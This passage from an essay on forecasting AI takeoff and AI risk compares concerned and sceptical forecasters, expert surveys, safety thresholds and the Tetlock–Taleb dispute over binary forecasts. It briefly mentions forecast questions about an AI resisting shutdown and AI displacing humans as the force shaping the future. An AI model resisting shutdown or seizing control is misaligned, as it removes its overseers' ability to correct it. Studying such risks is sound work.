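The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them is much larger than the usual one between experts and superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, a ratio of about eight. With only 22 participants, Rosenberg and colleagues also couldn't reliably rank most of the cruxes.

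Participants may have pictured different events when they answered the same question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically counts. Some of their apparent disagreement about consequences could therefore come from interpreting the question differently.

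The 2030 deadline limited how much any crux could change forecasts, since events in the first seven years may reveal little about the next seventy. The sceptics' low starting forecasts also limited it, because someone at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to later believing 1% or more. Several events together might change minds more than any one of them, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations, and the percentages in the table can't be added because the events are related.

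The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably can't find a single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. There can be exceptions, because people may agree on what would follow from an event and differ only on whether it will happen. But the concerned and sceptical camps did not find a dispute of that kind.

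### The longer run

The camps disagreed less when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe drop in human well-being.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

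(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

The concerned camp gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes over the thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The disagreement narrowed only because the question changed. The camps still differ greatly over timing, which these totals don't show, and someone deciding what to do this decade needs to know whether the danger is mostly in this century or after it.

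The timing dispute is partly about takeoff. Both camps thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned camp's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The typical sceptic therefore seems to expect at least 350 years between AI surpassing people at cognitive work and displacing them, a "slow takeoff" far longer than almost anything in the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

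The sceptics argued that the last few percent of tasks might be very hard to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that robots might lag behind AI's mental abilities. They also thought societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or might find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned camp.

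Some of the 405-year difference may still come from people reading the question differently. The commenter on the institute's summary asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers who served their interests, or if they slowly merged with machines. Some sceptics expected such a merger and thought it didn't fit the question. Separate questions about when AI would reach a stated level of ability and when people would give it control would show how much of the gap comes from disagreement about each.

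### Experts and superforecasters

In larger samples, experts and superforecasters agree much more than the two camps did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported in November 2025 that superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than its 339 experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts and superforecasters again in April and May 2026, their medians were still close.

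| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | |
| Year in which this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 | |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI can complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

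METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, so AI had passed the public's year-end forecast before the survey closed.

In 2025 and again nine months later, in 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the difference between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The question was the same both times, so a better question can't have caused the convergence. It is more likely that developments in AI during those months moved the superforecasters further because they had started lower.

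In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters also agreed that a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. As in the adversarial collaboration, people seem to agree more when a question is about harm less severe than extinction.

Individual experts disagreed widely even though the medians were similar. Across the panel's numeric questions, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. For example, a quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, so profession doesn't explain the disagreement.

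The panel's scenario question couldn't have revealed this. Its average answers, 28% for "slow" progress and 23% for "rapid", could come from experts who gave similar answers or were sharply divided. Researchers can distinguish these cases when each expert gives several quantiles, as on the numeric questions.

Some of these real differences will shrink as events settle the questions. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. The September 2026 proof about fluid flow should resolve the question as Yes whether AI or the mathematicians deserve the credit, because substantial help also counts. A Yes favors a forecaster who said 81% over one who said 30% by 1.4 bits of evidence, which is more than Yudkowsky gained over Christiano from the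 Olympiad bet.

The panel also differs from the leaders of the main AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. It is not yet clear how much of this gap is real disagreement, because the panel's median of 2050 depends on a demanding definition of AGI and the company leaders may have had a lower standard in mind.

### After both sides define AGI

Two widely read works published in April 2025 took opposing views of AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. But they counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so readers who took the title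 to mean that AI would change little misunderstood it.

Both sides thought the dispute was about more than words. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses why a middle ground is hard to find. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, called the main disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* because the group expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years.

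In November 2025, both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything else people do just as well, but faster and cheaper. This definition resolved a part of the dispute that was about wording, by splitting the question of whether AI is a normal technology into two. Both sides say that AI is broadly a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it won't be if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

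Other points of agreement are weaker because they concern only what is possible, and two people can both call an event possible when one gives it a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%. For example, both sides think AI may match or beat human experts on nearly all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

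They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, a claim that forecasters who are 55% sure and 99% sure of it can both accept. Kokotajlo's median date at the time was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they failed, much as Yudkowsky and Christiano had in 2021. The participants shared short-term forecasts, so comparing those forecasts didn't reveal their dispute about what would happen later.

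That dispute became clearer but did not narrow. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need to learn from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress. They also think that whether a system is AGI depends partly on its environment. So although the two sides share a definition, they disagree about whether laboratory tests alone could show that a system meets it.

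People who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do. Kapoor and colleagues devote six of their eleven points to safety and policy. Both sides want independent audits and more technical expertise in government, and both oppose letting current AI control critical systems on its own. Both would fund alignment research, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will also help manage its effects, while the *AI 2027* side expects those to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

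### Two scales instead of two camps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people don't have to choose between believing in rapid transformation and defending the world as it is. They chart views on two scales: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues put the view that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck in one corner. They attribute this view to many AI executives and, less obviously, to some of the industry's strongest critics. The opposite corner is for people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They place themselves in a third corner, high on both scales.

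Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly may be told that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think this is correct but ask whether trials could be made faster. Forecasters could estimate how long trials will take under different rules instead of arguing about whether trials will hold AI back.

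One person may expect modest AI that businesses adopt quickly, and another may expect very powerful AI that they adopt slowly. Both could forecast the same economic growth. A single answer about whether change will be fast or slow can hide this disagreement, but answers on the two scales show it. Davidson makes a similar distinction between capability takeoff and impact takeoff, but measures each as a length of time.

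The chart has no such units. It shows what people take seriously, not what they expect, so people with very different forecasts can end up in the same corner. Yudkowsky takes both AI's power and regulatory delays seriously, so he would share a corner with Kapoor and colleagues. Someone who expects superintelligence to overcome every bottleneck may have thought hard about bottlenecks and reached a different forecast. Dividing each scale in two gives four labels instead of two, which is clearer but still coarse.

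Kapoor and colleagues plan research that could do more to narrow the dispute. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, and they intend to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. In the same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and others judged that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The two sides may now have the near-term disagreement that the 2025 workshop failed to find, although Kapoor and colleagues give no date or probability to compare with that forecast.

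Research can get faster even if papers are rejected, because AI can speed up people's work long before it can work alone. A commenter on the joint statement asked about an intermediate case: if AI automates 60–70% of AI research tasks by 2027 but people still have to supply the creative ideas, would that be enough to start the acceleration that *AI 2027* describes? If both sides forecast how fast AI would improve in that case, they could find out whether they disagree about when AI will automate research or about what would follow.

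## When is a yes/no question the right choice?

A yes/no question works best when someone will act only if events pass a cut-off, and how far past it they go matters little. Many decisions about AI meet the first condition, but fewer meet the second. Philip Tetlock and Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, have argued for years about how much the second condition limits what yes/no forecasts can do.

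### Decisions that turn on a threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the loss has probability p, the precaution is worth its cost when pL > C, or p > C/L. Someone whose precaution costs 30% of the loss should act if the probability is above 30%, and needs only that probability from the forecaster.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) show how well such a rule can work. In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons. A government that acted whenever the experts' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the real cases, with false alarms in 4% of the others. The experts' 25-year forecasts were also good, though only three of the 23 countries they covered acquired the weapons.

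AI companies also tie precautions to thresholds, one of which concerns the speed of takeoff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards once AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or once automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. If developers would normally achieve a 9-fold gain in effective compute in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in the same time. To decide whether to strengthen its safeguards, the company needs a yes or no answer on whether the threshold has been met.

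A yes/no question can still be hard to answer. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. The range that METR later gave for Anthropic's speed-up includes values above and below the threshold. In February, Anthropic had judged that one of its models fell short of an earlier version of the threshold, but it found the judgment more subjective than it liked and published a risk report on the model anyway. When the measurement is this uncertain, it makes sense to act before the answer is clearly yes.

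A threshold is also useless if nobody will act on it. Anthropic used to require itself to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, partly because its competitors would not have stopped.

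### Cheap to answer and easy to trade

Readers need no statistics to understand a single probability, and estimating one takes less work than estimating five quantiles. Organisers can therefore use quick yes/no questions to decide where to spend forecasters' time, as the conditional trees study did.

Yes/no questions also suit markets because both sides know the most they can lose. Someone who sells a Yes share for $0.30 can lose at most $0.70. Someone who charges $28 for a contract that pays $1 per month of takeoff would lose $1,172 if takeoff lasted a century. A platform would have to cap the payout or require a very large deposit from the seller.

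Much of forecasting research's track record comes from yes/no questions. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe a geopolitical forecasting contest that their Good Judgment Project won by training forecasters, putting the best into elite teams and adjusting the combined forecasts. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the project's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25–70% lower (better) than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The Brier score let the researchers compare forecasts about subjects as different as bond yields and the fall of a government.

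Researchers now compare people with AI in the same way. According to Epoch AI, models tested on ForecastBench estimate the probabilities of future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, so the comparison relies on a fixed set of past forecasts.

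### Equal probability, unequal loss

Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished yes/no bets from exposures whose gain or loss depends on the size of an event in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. They warned that people often confuse the two, and that using yes/no bets to insure against open-ended losses can be disastrous. Taleb gives the example of Morgan Stanley in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*. It correctly predicted the American mortgage crisis but protected itself only against a small fall in prices. Prices fell much further, and the bank lost billions.

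Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, makes the argument mathematically. Let P(K) be the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold K. The expected loss from events beyond the threshold is

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

A yes/no forecast supplies P(K), which settles the first term. The integral depends on how quickly the probability falls for larger and larger losses.

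Suppose road accidents and epidemics each have a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people in a country next year. If deaths from road accidents follow the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, they average about 1,150 in the years when they pass 1,000. If deaths from epidemics follow a power law, the chance of more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and the average beyond the threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, or 7,250 deaths when α = 1.16. Multiplied by the 1% chance, years above the threshold add 11.5 expected deaths a year for road accidents and 72.5 for epidemics. A forecaster who says 1% for both gets the same expected Brier score on each, although the expected deaths from epidemics in such years are about six times as high.

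The gap can be much larger. With α = 1.05, epidemics would average 21,000 deaths in the bad years, and if α is 1 or less, only the size of the population limits the average. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied pandemics over 2,500 years and found that their death tolls fall in this most extreme class.

Greater uncertainty can even make an above-average loss less likely while raising the expected loss from such cases. If the log standard deviation of a lognormal loss rises from 0.5 to 2 and its mean stays the same, the chance of a loss above the mean falls from 40% to 16%, but the share of the expected loss that comes from such cases rises from 60% to 84%. Someone who looked only at the probability would see a decrease in danger and miss the increase in expected loss from these cases.

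During the COVID-19 pandemic, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called superforecasting a "masquerade". They accused its supporters of using tournaments to assess extreme risks, a task they thought required extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events. Taleb accepted that people can become good at yes/no predictions with quick feedback, and considered such predictions suitable for elections and sports but not for revolutions or market crashes.

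### Tetlock's reply

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered that they had never designed tournaments to measure extreme risks. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts, who needed questions that resolved soon enough to learn from the results. The organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10–90% chance, because nearly everyone would correctly predict that a nuclear war won't start tomorrow.

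Their second argument was that precaution also requires estimating probabilities. People can tell a worst-case story about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Anyone who would ban some technologies but not others must be judging which stories are more plausible, even if they never write down a number. Tetlock and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters estimate probabilities and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. They illustrated this with hypothetical figures based loosely on tournament results.

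| Real threats caught | False alarms with ordinary forecasters | False alarms with superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 84% | 67% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

The figures also lend Taleb some support. Using superforecasters lowers the false alarm rate by 15 percentage points when the goal is to catch half the threats, but by only 6 points when the goal is to miss almost none. False alarms are a bigger problem when real threats are rare. If only one in 10,000 possible threats were real, and forecasters matched the nuclear experts' record of catching 82% of real threats and wrongly flagging 4% of the rest, there would be about 490 false alarms for every real threat caught.

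Tetlock and colleagues agree that extreme risks call for full probability distributions and for scores that heavily penalize forecasters who dismiss unlikely events. They expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, but say nobody knows where the benefit ends. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) go further and call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

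### The rejoinder

In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the proposed division of labour, saying that skill at estimating P(K) provides no information about G(K). They also said that the 2013 paper had denied that the two approaches were complementary, whereas Tetlock's side remembered it as recognising that they were.

They added that a small error in a probability can produce a much larger error in the estimated size of a loss. On a bell curve centred on zero, a 1-in-200 loss is 11% larger than a 1-in-100 loss. On a power law with α = 0.5, it is four times as large. They also challenged Tetlock to show that refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

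Under the rule p > C/L, a better probability estimate is valuable when it moves past the point where someone would act. Moving from 15% to 17% changes the decision only for someone whose precaution costs between 15% and 17% of the loss. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a president would have done in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. That change matters for any precaution that costs between 1% and 10% of the loss, which probably includes many of the useful ones.

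P(K), the probability of a loss above K, gives some information about G(K), the expected loss from such events. For a power law with α above 1, G(K) = P(K) × K × α/(α − 1), so raising P(K) from 1% to 10% makes the expected loss ten times as large if the tail keeps its shape. Changing α from 2 to 1.05 also makes it about ten times as large, so a planner needs estimates of both P(K) and α. A forecaster's record on yes/no questions doesn't show whether they can judge α.

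### What remains unresolved

Neither side showed whether people who forecast well on questions in the 10–90% range also forecast rare or extreme events well. In a test of AI models published in November 2026, Lee and colleagues replayed simulated worlds 1,000 times each to estimate the true probability of even rare events. In a city simulation, the rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the 24 models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models did better on both mid-range and rare events, which suggests that skill at one carries over to the other.

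The strategy game Freeciv gave a less encouraging result. The models that did best on rare events were the ones that gave low probabilities to everything, which made them worse on middling events. The models also underestimated large values. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded their 75th percentiles 56% of the time instead of 25%. Models can therefore give rare events too much probability and still expect too little of extreme quantities, as Taleb had warned that people might. (In this version of the benchmark, more capable models did better on numeric questions at every range, so the reversal in the earlier Freeciv study may depend on how the researchers set up the test.)

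There is less evidence about people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an experiment from 2021–2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. The actual scores fell far into the upper tail of their predicted distributions. The superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did, despite their good record on yes/no questions about geopolitics.

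Asking for whole distributions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts by tail features such as α, even when forecasters report their entire distribution. For example, a forecast that mixes a one-in-a-billion chance of a power-law loss into a bell curve would get almost the same score as the bell curve alone, but its expected loss could be infinite. Tetlock's side is right to want distributions for extreme risks, but scores alone can't show which forecaster's tail estimates to trust.

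### Choosing a format

Organisers can start by asking which answers would lead someone to act differently. A sensible rule is then to use the question format that needs the fewest resources and could still produce one of those answers.

| The decision depends on | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Whether events pass one known cut-off | A yes/no question at that cut-off |
| Several cut-offs, or users with different ones | A ladder of yes/no questions |
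| How large or how long something will be | Quantiles |
| Rare but enormous losses | Quantiles, plus a separate estimate of the average loss beyond the highest one |
| What would follow from an earlier event | A conditional question |

The distribution of possible outcomes can change the initial choice. One probability is enough if outcomes just past the cut-off and far past it have similar consequences. But if the worst few cases account for most of the expected loss, an estimate of L is also needed to work out how much to spend on the precaution, even when there is only one action to take.

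A yes/no question also suits forecasters who have little time. In two minutes, a forecaster may be able to think carefully about one probability but not about five quantiles. A platform can ask everyone the yes/no question and pay a smaller group to provide the distribution.

Extreme cases are less of a problem for yes/no questions about the length of takeoff than for those about deaths in an epidemic. A takeoff can't be shorter than zero, and one lasting centuries is the least urgent possibility, so a few yes/no questions with well-chosen cut-offs can cover most decisions. The harm that takeoff might cause is more like the deaths in an epidemic, and a yes/no question about it would leave out much more information.

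### "Will takeoff be fast?", rewritten

A replacement for the question needs a defined start and end. The start could borrow Anthropic's standard and be the date when AI could do the work of every research scientist and engineer at a leading AI company, for at most five times the cost. The end could be the date when AI beats the best human experts on new problems in at least 18 of 20 fields listed in advance, with judges who don't know whose answers they are marking. A panel named beforehand would rule on both dates. Assuming that AI reaches the starting level, forecasters would then answer three questions:

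1. How many months will pass between the start and the end? Give the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. "Never" is a permitted answer, and the interval counts as zero if AI reaches the end level first.
2. What is the chance that the end comes within 3 months of the start? Within 12? Within 36?
3. What is the chance that the end comes within 12 months if AI makes at least a year's progress, at the old human pace, in the first 3 months? What is it otherwise?

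The two levels stop people from using the same word for different intervals. The quantiles show how uncertain each forecaster is, and allowing "never" avoids assuming that takeoff must finish.

If forecasters are consistent, a ladder of yes/no questions with different deadlines adds little to their quantiles, but the questions are easier to trade and closer to actual decisions. For example, a government might manage only emergency measures in 3 months, a new budget in 12 and a new regulator in 36. The ladder can also be used to check whether forecasters are consistent. Someone whose 25% quantile is 8 months and whose median is 24 months must put the chance of a takeoff within 12 months between 25% and 50%.

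The conditional question helps locate disagreements. Suppose this person answers 34% for 12 months, then 60% if early progress is fast and 10% if it isn't. These answers imply a 48% chance of fast early progress. Another forecaster might also say 34% overall, but give 35% and 33% in the two cases. The two forecasters agree about the length of takeoff but not about whether a burst of early progress would make it shorter.

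The set also needs a fallback in case the panel disbands or the tests are discontinued, as the Loebner competition was. A council appointed at the start could estimate the missing date and publish a range. If it could say only that takeoff lasted between 10 and 14 months, it would resolve the 3-month question No and the 36-month question Yes, and annul the 12-month question.

Even with good rules, forecasters would wait years for feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record on AGI itself. These tournaments could show whose short-term forecasts deserve attention, but not whether the same people can predict what happens after AI takes over research.

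The three questions also leave out how smoothly AI improves between the two levels, whether one company gets far ahead, and how soon the economy changes. If a catastrophe came before AI reached the end level, the panel might not be there to record it. The largest omission is how much harm a takeoff would do. Two people could answer every question identically while one expects a ten-week takeoff to go well and the other expects it to kill everyone.
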